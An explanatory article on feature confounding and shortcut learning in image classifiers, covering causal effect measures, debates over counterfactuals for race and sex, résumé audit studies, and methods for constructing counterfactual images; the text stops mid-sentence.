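# Constructed counterfactual inputs for telling apart features that always occur together

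## What is feature confounding, and how can a constructed input resolve it?

In machine learning, feature confounding occurs when two or more properties of the data appear together so consistently that nobody can tell from the data which of them a classifier is using. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Instead, developers collect inputs with correct labels (the training data), and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its labels match the correct ones. A feature is any property of the input that could help the network choose the right label, such as the animal's shape or the grass under its feet. A candidate feature is one that the classifier might be using.

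Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that detects grass will get most of them right without having learned anything about cows. Grass is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the one the designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

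*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes such a failure in a commercial labelling service. Given a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". These examples are only anecdotal, but the paper also reports error rates for a network trained on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. The network mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the same cameras and 41% of pictures from cameras at other sites. Background probably accounts for much of that gap, though lighting and viewpoint also change with the site.

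Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study the background separately from the bird, pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). In the training images, 95% of the birds have the matching background (*Just Train Twice*, 2021), and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The weakness was still present in *Mind the Tail* (2026), where training on a randomly chosen subset of Waterbirds gave 52.3% accuracy on the worst combination.

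### When no exceptions are left

Waterbirds at least contains some mismatched images. When a dataset has such exceptions, it makes sense to examine them before constructing new inputs. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, does this. It collects the training texts that contain a suspect cue but whose correct label differs from the cue's usual one, and checks whether the classifier still gives the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. It then generates new texts, a more demanding step, only for the cues that pass this check.

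When two features always occur together, there are no examples to collect that show one without the other. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a case deliberately constructed from photographs of fireboats and lifeboats. Fireboats often spray a jet of water, which is a known shortcut for classifiers. A classifier trained on the unfiltered photographs scored at least 99.6% on held-out images and left nothing to repair, so a correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier depends on it. The experimenters then used an automatic detector to filter the training images, keeping only fireboats with a detected jet and lifeboats without one. In the remaining 1,406 images, "is a fireboat" and "has a jet" always coincided, according to the detector.

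More data of the same sort does not help tell the features apart. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains why formally, using the set of all classifiers whose expected error on a data source *p* is at most some small *ε*. Any two classifiers in this set give nearly identical answers on inputs from *p*, whether those inputs were used for training or held back for testing. A perfect test score therefore shows that a classifier belongs to the set, but not which member it is. Geirhos and colleagues give an example with drawings of stars and moons, in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each sort the drawings perfectly, the last because the moons are smaller. The network they trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects around.

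There is also a definition of confounding in the language of causal models, which Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Features jointly generate an image, and common causes behind the features, the confounders, make them vary together. For two features A and B, the ordered pair (A, B) is unconfounded if and only if

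p(A | do(B)) = p(A | B).

The right-hand side is the probability of A among inputs observed to have a given value of B. The left-hand side is the probability of A when someone intervenes to set B to that value, which cuts B off from its usual causes. Seeing grass in a photograph makes a cow likely, but putting grass under a camel does not produce a cow, so the two sides differ and the features are confounded.

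In the model of Reddy and colleagues no feature causes another. Setting B therefore leaves A as it was, p(A | do(B)) equals p(A), and "unconfounded" comes to the same thing as statistically independent. Their measure of confounding adds up the divergence between the two sides of the equation in both directions, and under this model it works out at twice the mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

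CNF(A; B) = 2 · I(A; B).

For two yes-or-no features, each present half the time, the measure is 2 bits if they always match, about 1.43 bits if they match 95% of the time, and zero if they are independent. Setting either feature independently of the other brings the measure to zero, which is the formal reason to construct inputs. However, the measure describes only the data, and a classifier trained on data at 2 bits may still be using the intended feature, but the data cannot show whether it is.

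### Four rules and two kinds of test

Lee and colleagues use the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. Let A be "the animal has a cow's shape" and B "the ground is grass", and let the classifier output 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". Every natural photograph has both features or neither. An off-diagonal input has only one of them, and is either a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The data don't determine the classifier's output for either kind, so there are four possible rules.

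| Input | Rule "A" | Rule "B" | Rule "A and B" | Rule "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (natural) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camel on sand (natural) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand (A without B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel on grass (B without A) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an experimenter pastes a cow onto sand. If the classifier outputs 1, that rules out "B" and "A and B", but leaves "A" and "A or B". If it outputs 0, "B" and "A and B" remain instead. Testing only one kind of off-diagonal input always leaves two possible rules, however many examples the experimenter makes. Adding a camel on grass identifies the rule, because each of the four rules gives a different pair of outputs for the two images.

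Lee and colleagues train several classifiers that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, then use a few labels to pick one. They write that the label of a single image of a cow in the desert resolves the ambiguity. That is true in their example, where the choice is between an animal classifier and a background classifier. If the mixed rules are also candidates, that image provides only half of the test needed.

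Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, give good reason to think that mixed rules, which depend on both features, are realistic. They borrowed a distinction from cognitive psychology between learners that use as few features as they need and learners that judge by overall similarity to remembered examples, which involves many features at once. In their experiments one feature, say colour, determines the label and another, say shape, is a distraction. They tested each learner on a green circle, where green is the correct cue, after training it either without any circles or with circles that were always purple and had the opposite label. A learner that uses colour alone does equally well in both cases, as a linear model did. A similarity-based model did much worse after seeing the purple circles, and small neural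 networks fell in between. From experiments that also included text and images, they conclude that standard neural networks lean towards similarity. Any network being tested may therefore depend on both features, often as a matter of degree, so we need a way to calculate how much each feature contributes.

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features. Three yes-or-no features that always agree leave six unseen combinations, and so 64 possible rules. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), the source of the term "off-diagonal", uses features with several values. If shapes label the rows of a grid and colours label the columns, the confounded training images lie along the diagonal. One test image is a small blue triangle, whose size points to label 1, shape to label 2 and colour to label 3. A network's answer separates the three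 single-feature rules, but not rules that mix features. On simple drawn shapes, all three types of network tested followed colour almost exclusively, or at least far more than any other feature.

Their experiment with faces gave a less clear result. The networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, but none of these cues explained their perfect score on the diagonal faces. Scimeca and colleagues suspect a further cue that nobody had labelled, which a table of rules would miss because it covers only the features someone chose to include.

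### Pairs, and three uses for them

An off-diagonal input is more informative when compared with its ordinary counterpart. If a classifier outputs 1 for a cow on grass and 0 for the same cow on sand, the cow's breed and pose cannot explain the difference. These images form a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ in only one feature. The ideal way to make such a pair is to recover every feature of the original image, change one, and regenerate the image from the modified features, a procedure Reddy and colleagues also take from Pearl.

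"Counterfactual" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), a counterfactual is an altered image that a program finds by searching for changes that flip the classifier's prediction. The finding is what changed in the image. For example, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the search on a classifier of smiling faces made a watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged. In a counterfactual pair, the experimenter instead chooses which feature to change, and the finding is the classifier's prediction.

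Constructed inputs have three uses, each with different requirements. The first, probing a trained classifier, requires no correct label. The experimenter looks at the pattern of answers the classifier gives, and doesn't have to decide which feature it should follow to learn that it follows the background.

Training on constructed inputs does require a label, and choosing that label means deciding which rule is right. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) applies this approach to Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label regardless of the background. As the table shows, cows on sand labeled "cow" count against "B" and "A and B" but not against "A or B", so a network trained with only these images added could still label every patch of grass a cow. Someone must also decide which edited images are fit to use. In some experiments in *Mitigating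 Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person viewed each edited image beside the original and accepted or discarded the edit.

Sometimes the designers have not said which rule they want, and a person must be asked about the constructed input. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to harm a bystander agree whenever one of the tracks is empty, or when fewer people stand on the current track than on the other, so labels for these common cases cannot tell the two value systems apart. The method therefore synthesises the rare case in which they conflict and asks the user about it. The users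 in the experiments were simulated, so the results do not show how well real people answer such questions.

### Unnatural inputs and unintended changes

A colour image 64 pixels wide and 64 high is a list of 12,288 numbers. Numbers picked at random almost always produce coloured static. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all such lists, and this region is called the data manifold (a manifold is a generalised surface). A photo of a cow stays in this region if the cow's head is turned slightly, but changing the pixels at random moves the image off-manifold.

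An input that separates features that usually occur together can still be realistic. Beery and colleagues, for example, had photographs of cows on beaches. Other inputs are unrealistic, such as the cat with an elephant's skin that Geirhos and colleagues show as an example of a network following texture. The more useful an input is for separating the rules, the stranger it may have to be, and the 2019 method of Reddy and colleagues has an explicit setting for this trade-off. It scores each hypothetical case by how informative it is plus a weight times the logarithm of its probability under a model of realistic behaviour. With the weight at zero, the cases can become incomprehensible to the user, and with a high weight they can become too ordinary to be informative.

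Constructed inputs differ from adversarial examples, which also make classifiers fail. An attacker makes an adversarial example by searching for a change that causes an error but is too small for a person to notice. Putting a cow on sand is a large change that anyone can see and name, and the person who makes it need not know how the classifier will respond. Counterfactuals found by search, such as the smiling-face ones, fall between the two, because a program searches for a change that alters the prediction, but a person can recognise what changed.

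If the classifier gives 1 for the cow on grass and 0 for the same cow pasted onto sand, this suggests that it depends on the grass, but that conclusion could be wrong for two reasons. First, the pasted image may be so unlike any natural one that the result reveals little about how the classifier treats real photographs. Second, the editing may have changed more than the background. It may have removed the cow's shadow along with the grass, which is an off-target change, or left a hard outline around the animal, which is an artifact of the construction. The classifier may have responded to either of these changes.

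## What does it mean to change one feature and hold the rest fixed?

The difference between a classifier's outputs on a counterfactual pair is the effect of one feature on one image. Averaged over many pairs, it becomes the feature's average effect, which is how much the output changes when someone switches feature A from absent to present and leaves everything else alone. For a classifier f and an image I, with E standing for the average,

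effect of A = E[f(I) | do(A = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(A = 0)].

It is much easier to compare natural images that have A with natural images that lack it:

plain difference = E[f(I) | A = 1] − E[f(I) | A = 0].

The two can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier's score for "cow" is 0.2 + 0.6B, where B is again 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The animal's shape, A, doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose also that B matches A in 95% of the photographs, for cows and camels alike. Cows then stand on grass 95% of the time and have an average score of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. Camels stand on grass 5% of the time and average 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. The plain difference is 0.54, almost as large as the effect of the grass, which is 0.6. But replacing the cow with a camel on the same ground wouldn't change the score, so the effect of A is zero.

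### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced this average effect as a way to explain image classifiers. A "concept" in their paper is a property that a person can name, such as the presence of a car, so it corresponds to a candidate feature. For a concept C₀,

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

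The subscript g stands for the process that produces the images. The formula includes it because pasting the same cut-out car into every picture may affect the classifier differently from photographing a street with a car in it.

To compare the effect with the plain difference, they drew images of a single bar. The bar's orientation was the label and its colour, red or green, was the concept. Since they controlled the drawing, they could recolour each bar without changing anything else and calculate the effect exactly. They trained a network on each of four mixtures.

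| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of colour | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The 0.21 in the top row is about what a network that used only orientation would produce. With equal numbers of each orientation, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so such a network would have a plain difference of 0.20. In the 99%-to-1% mixture, its plain difference would be 0.98, and that of a network that used only colour would be 1.00. The effect of colour would be 0 for the orientation network and 1 for the colour network. The measured effect is between these, at 0.58, so that network probably used both features.

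A second experiment used photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with the same cut-out object pasted in at the same size and place. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object, its effect was 0.694 and the plain difference was 0.841. Goyal and colleagues chose these two scenes because they are easy to confuse. With scenes that were easier to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object, and its effect was zero. The strength of a shortcut therefore depends on both the correlation in the data and how hard the intended feature is to learn.

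### Rules that an average hides

Even an exact average effect doesn't identify the rule a classifier follows. Suppose the classifier follows the rule "A and B", so it outputs 1 only when an image has both a cow (A) and grass (B). Adding or removing the cow then changes the output only when there is grass. If half of the images have grass, the average effect of A is 0.5, but other rules give the same average.

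| Rule | Effect of A with B present | Effect of A with B absent | Average effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Measuring the average effect of B does not distinguish the last three rules, because it is also 0.5 for each of them if half of the images contain a cow. The average also depends on how common the other feature is. If only 10% of images had grass and 10% had cows, "A and B" would give each feature an average effect of 0.1. An experimenter could dismiss both as weak, even though the animal's shape completely determines the output when the background is grass. The experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of A separately with B present and with B absent.

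Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use two scores that depend on the starting image. Necessity applies to images that have the feature and get a positive output, and is the probability that removing the feature makes the output negative. Sufficiency applies to images that lack the feature and get a negative output, and is the probability that adding it makes the output positive:

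NEC = P(output 0 after do(A = 0) | A = 1, output 1)

SUF = P(output 1 after do(A = 1) | A = 0, output 0).

When A and B always coincide in the natural images, these scores distinguish the four yes-or-no rules. The rule "A" scores 1 on both necessity and sufficiency, and "B" scores 0 on both. "A and B" scores 1 on necessity and 0 on sufficiency, because taking the cow off the grass changes the output but adding a cow to the sand does not. "A or B" scores 0 on necessity and 1 on sufficiency.

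Alipour and colleagues applied the scores to a face classifier. When their program edited one attribute of a face, some other attributes changed too. They consider this a strength because attributes occur together in real faces, so the edited face is more realistic. But these changes are off-target by the definition at the start of this section, so the score no longer measures the effect of one attribute alone.

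### Total and direct effects

When an editor switches the sex of a person in a photograph, the measured effect can depend on whether hair length changes too. Suppose a classifier's score for "nurse" is 0.3, plus 0.4 if the hair is long, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the photographs have long hair. If the editor keeps the hair as it was, switching from man to woman doesn't change the score, so the direct effect of sex is zero. If the hair follows the pattern in the photographs, the score rises by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24 on average. This is the total effect, which includes the effect of sex through hair.

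The textbook example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The total effect is how admission would change if an applicant's sex were changed and their choice of department changed with it. The controlled direct effect is how admission would change if everyone applied to one department, such as mathematics, and only the sex stated on the form were changed. The natural direct effect also involves changing only the form, but applicants stay in the departments they chose.

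CaCE is a direct effect because it is defined by setting one concept and leaving the others unchanged. In Goyal and colleagues' example of a "doctor" classifier, the ideal edit would replace each male doctor with a female doctor dressed and positioned the same way. They note that changing one concept alone may be impossible when concepts exclude each other.

The 0.24 is also the plain difference in score between the photographs of women and those of men. In the cow example the plain difference was misleading, because moving a cow onto sand doesn't bring grass with it. Whether hair should change along with sex depends on causes outside the classifier, so it can't be determined from the classifier's scores.

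### Categories made of the features one would hold fixed

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that for categories such as sex, race and religion, it may not make sense to hold the other features fixed. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without disturbing the others. As a counterexample, they argue that Sunday Mass and the belief in papal infallibility are part of what being Catholic is, rather than causes or effects of it, much as hydrogen is part of what water is. They call such features constitutive. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday Shabbat at a temple, modularity would imply that "Catholic" kept its present meaning and all its other effects, which is hard to believe.

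They argue that sex is similar. People associate mathematics with men, and more men apply to study it. If such patterns are part of what sex means socially, holding the department fixed does not isolate "sex itself". They also doubt that an isolated trait would explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes don't affect anyone's standing in society.

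Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that an individual case is easy to edit. Someone can tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and record the decision. But they deny that the result isolates the effect of "Catholic" from that of papal infallibility. Edited photographs are also changes to individual cases, so the measurement stands and the objection concerns only what the experimenter may call it. The objection also depends on papal infallibility being constitutive of Catholicism, which they don't insist on, and they offer no test for which features are constitutive.

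Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that race often allows too many possible interventions. One could change a person's appearance, change how others see the person, or imagine the person in a society without racial disparities, and each is a different experiment. The experimenter should name one and defend it as a test of the discrimination in question. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) likewise proposes leaving the social category out of the diagram and including at most one constitutive feature, chosen because an intervention on it makes sense.

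This reply is particularly convincing for classifiers, because a classifier receives only the input. Shortening the hair in a picture and leaving the rest alone has a definite effect on the score, whatever one thinks sex is. But someone still has to argue that the effect of hair is evidence of how the classifier treats women. That step can matter in court. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that most causal research defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and that researchers commonly equate this with "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination.

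The usual requirement, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out, is to ask how someone would have fared if only their race had been different. In *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), Leavitt argues that holding all else equal is a choice, not a requirement of credible causal inference. His effects compare y(1, v) with y(0, v′), the same decision-maker's responses to two people of different races whose other traits, v and v′, may differ. For example, a prosecutor might read the file of a Black person arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The all-else-equal comparison is with a White person arrested in Brownsville. The within-race comparison lets the place of arrest vary with race as it usually does, so the White person might have been arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters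 favour Hispanic candidates and found no preference in the all-else-equal comparison but a positive one in the within-race comparison.

A classifier applies the same function to every input, so its within-category effect in natural images is the plain difference. In the cow example that difference is 0.54, but the right answer is zero because nobody thinks grass is part of what it is to be a cow. If it were, 0.54 would be correct. It is harder to decide whether to count hair as part of sex, or neighbourhood as part of race.

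### Swapping names on job applications

Hiring studies have faced this problem for decades. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each a name that sounded either White or African-American. Résumés with White names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 with African-American names. Better qualifications brought nearly 30% more callbacks for White names but a smaller gain for African-American names, so a single average would have hidden how the gap depended on the rest of the résumé.

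Random assignment shows that the names caused the gap in callbacks, but a name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether class explained the gap. About 92% of mothers who gave their babies the White names had finished high school, compared with 61% for the African-American women's names and 67% for the African-American men's names. If employers were reacting to class, names given by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each group. In all four groups of race and sex, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was slightly or moderately negative, though never statistically significant. With at most nine names in a group, this is weak evidence against the class explanation.

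Employers also don't see birth records, and what they infer from a name may differ from what the records show. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in five surveys what they associated with 1,000 names. Respondents associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower income or a lower class than White names. Stating a person's education did not remove the difference between Black and White names, and even an Ivy League degree only narrowed it. But the surveys asked about the names directly, and a recruiter skimming applications may not think about class at all.

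Crabtree and colleagues leave open whether the class signal is part of the effect to be measured or a source of error. If employers reject Black applicants because they assume those applicants are poorer, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and removing it would remove part of the total effect. A researcher who wants the direct effect has to hold perceived class fixed. Among other options, they suggest varying race and class separately, which produces all four combinations, as with the cows and camels on grass and sand.

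Choosing names that signal race without class is difficult, though. Highly educated Black mothers more often give names such as Jalen and Nia, but Gaddis (2017) found in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that people were less likely to perceive these names as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. If a study used Jalen and Nia and found a smaller gap in callbacks, it could be because employers no longer inferred a lower class or because fewer of them noticed the applicant's race.

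## How are images made in which the features come apart?

An experimenter can replace the name on a résumé without changing any other word, because the name has its own line. To change the background or the animal in a photograph, someone has to decide which pixels belong to it and what to put in their place. The methods differ in how much of this work a program does.

### Cutting and pasting

The simplest method, also used to make Waterbirds, is to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto another. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this for nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program traced each object's outline, and people removed the worst cut-outs from the test images. The experimenters then pasted each object onto a background from another photograph, either of the same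 class or of a random class.

Comparing the pasted images with the originals would greatly overstate the effect of the background. One network scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random backgrounds. Accuracy fell by the first 13.9 points even though the background still matched the label. Rough edges and traces of the old background around the cut-out probably explain part of this drop. Only the other 6.0 points, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, measure the effect of changing the background's class. The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

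A search for the worst background for each object found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is much higher than the gap because an object counts if even one of the many backgrounds succeeds. Some backgrounds were unusually effective, though, and the best insect background made the classifier label 52% of non-insect objects "insect".

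Removing an object is harder than moving it, because something has to fill the hole. Xiao and colleagues covered it with a repeated strip of the surrounding background. They avoided inpainting networks, which fill gaps with plausible content, because one might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. The filled rectangle still revealed the object's size. A network trained on cut-out objects on black backgrounds scored about 23% on images with no object, compared with 11% for guessing.

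An experimenter can also remove the scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or a random pattern in which fine detail is weaker than coarse detail, roughly as in photographs. None of these backgrounds indicates a class, but a dog on plain black is an unusual image. In all these versions, the object keeps the lighting and pose of its original photograph but usually loses its shadow.

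### Separate generators for shape, texture and background

A texture covers the same pixels as the shape it fills, so scissors can't separate them. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use three neural networks instead. One draws a mask m, which is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside it. Another draws the object's texture f, and another the background b. A fixed formula combines them at every pixel:

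image = m × f + (1 − m) × b.

During training, all three networks receive the same class label and the same random numbers. Their combined image has to resemble the one that BigGAN, an existing image generator, makes from the same inputs. Further penalties push the mask towards a clean outline, the texture towards patches taken from the object, and the background towards a scene with no object in it. After training, the user can give each network a different label and get, for example, an ostrich's outline with a strawberry's texture under water. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations.

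Sauer and Geiger tested whether the features were separate by training classifiers on the images. In one test, the original training data were handwritten digits whose own texture and background texture both matched the label. A classifier trained only on these digits scored 10.1% when the textures were random, which is what guessing would achieve. Adding the constructed images to its training data raised this to 85.7%. On ImageNet, they trained a classifier with a separate output for each feature and tested it on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The output trained on shape gave the shape's label rather than the texture's in 54.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the output trained on texture. The background gap shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 points.

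Separating the features made the images less realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, BigGAN scored 203 and the combined images scored 130. Without the texture penalty, the score rose to 198, but the mask then covered nearly the whole picture and the texture network drew everything, including the background. A high quality score is therefore not evidence that a generator has separated the features.

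"Shape" here means only the outline recorded by the mask, so an animal's eyes count as texture. The formula assumes one object in front of a distinct background, which rules out most medical images. When the object was very small, such as a bird high in the sky, its "texture" contained a lot of sky.

### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

The methods so far assemble a new image from parts. A diffusion model can alter an existing photograph according to a text. To train one, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

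xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

As the step number t rises, aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the last image is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, runs this process on a compressed representation of the image rather than its pixels.

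To make the image follow the prompt more closely, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty text. The program then exaggerates the difference, which is called guidance:

prediction = empty + w × (prompted − empty).

If the two predictions for some value are 0.20 and 0.22, a guidance weight w of 7.5 gives 0.35.

Editing a real photograph requires the noise from which the model would have generated it. If sampling adds no fresh randomness, the program can find that noise by running the steps backwards from the photograph, a process called inversion. But strong guidance magnifies small errors, so running the steps forwards again may produce a visibly different picture. Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the numerical code of the empty text at each step until the forward steps reproduce the photograph.

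The editor can now change the prompt, say from "a dog in the sun" to "a dog in the snow", and run the steps forwards from the recovered noise. Changing even one word can alter the whole image. To limit this, a technique called prompt-to-prompt reuses the original image's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image depends on each word and on the other parts. Reusing the maps for more of the steps preserves more of the original image, including its layout, but makes large edits, such as replacing the background, harder.

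A mask gives more direct control. At each step, the program keeps the edited values inside the mask and restores the original ones outside it, with the right amount of noise added. This is Sauer and Geiger's formula applied repeatedly, which lets the model blend the edges. But a mask protects regions rather than features, so if it covers a coat, the coat's cut may change along with its colour. If the edit removes a person, their shadow remains outside the mask.

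### From a caption to an edited image

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole sequence, including the choice of what to change. A captioning program first describes the photograph. A language model then rewrites the caption, changing only one of five things: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (a photograph might become a painting). Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption, using null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt. The experimenters then compare the classifier's output on the two images.

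The program filters both the captions and the images. It discards a new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the words they replaced or to the label, since an edit close to the label might change the correct answer. It checks the images with CLIP, a network that converts pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. The change in these numbers from the old picture to the new one must point in a similar direction to the change from the old caption to the new one. The program tries several settings for how long to reuse the attention maps and applies this test to the results. The edited picture must also match the new caption better than the old one.

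Prabhu and colleagues edited photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to depend on context, and tested four existing classifiers. As a control, they inverted and regenerated the photographs without changing the caption. As a baseline, they replaced a random word instead of using the trained language model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Classifier | Original | Regenerated, no edit | Random word replaced | LANCE edit |
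|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNext | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

The control shows that inversion and regeneration did little harm by themselves. It doesn't cover artifacts that appear only when the caption changes.

Fifteen people also rated 50 of the edits. On five-point scales, their ratings averaged 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for changing only what was relevant and 3.7 for carrying out the edit, where background edits scored lowest at 3.3. They judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. Even a perfect classifier would lose about 5 points on the other 5%, which is comparable to the measured drops of 4.2 to 8.0 points. One such edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar".

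Individual image pairs are more convincing than the averages. Changing huskies to schnauzers in front of a dog sled made ResNet-50 miss the sled, which suggests that it depended on the breed. Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence most, but some of that effect may come from the amount of repainting, because these edits repaint the largest part of the picture and both rises and falls in confidence add to the measured effect.

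The raters also found unintended changes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the editing model also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender, because it had itself learned that these features go together.

### Starting from the classifier's output

LANCE changes a feature and then checks the classifier's prediction. The method in the smiling-face example instead searches for an image that flips the prediction, which can reveal a feature that nobody thought to list, such as the watermark.

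Searching by changing the pixels in whichever direction raises the classifier's score fastest tends to produce adversarial examples. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image, where each number lies between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 is barely visible, but if the numbers with positive weights go up and the others go down, the score rises by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.2. If the changes went up and down at random, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.01. The search finds the coordinated change long before it finds an image of a different animal, because the coordinated change is so much smaller. Neural networks often behave like weighted sums over small changes.

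Penalising large changes doesn't solve this, since the adversarial change is already small. Limiting the number of altered pixels would rule out legitimate changes such as different lighting, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, searches among the images that a generator can draw. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. Starting from the code that best reproduces the original, the program repeatedly applies

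z ← z + η · ∇f(G(z)),

where f is the classifier's score, η is the step size and ∇ is the direction in z that raises the score fastest. It stops when the score reaches a chosen target. A good generator of faces can draw a wider smile but has few ways to add a faint pattern of static, so the search has to change something visible. In a test on handwritten digits, 64 numbers described each 784-pixel image. The classifier had misread a 6 as a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the upper left until the output became 6.

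To identify what each edit changed, Goldwasser and Hooker train a predictor for each labelled attribute, such as lipstick or glasses, and score how much its output changes between the original face and the edited one. When the scores were averaged over 100 faces per classifier, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the features associated with "young", "attractive" and "female". The scores cover only labelled attributes. One edit for the gender classifier cut a face's hair short, but the scores did not reflect this because the dataset has no label for hair length. The generator also reproduced some faces poorly, altering the eyes or hair before the search began.

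Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use other classifiers to identify the changes. They search a generator's latent codes for an image that lowers the output of a base classifier, and then run a second classifier on the same pair of images. Their measure is

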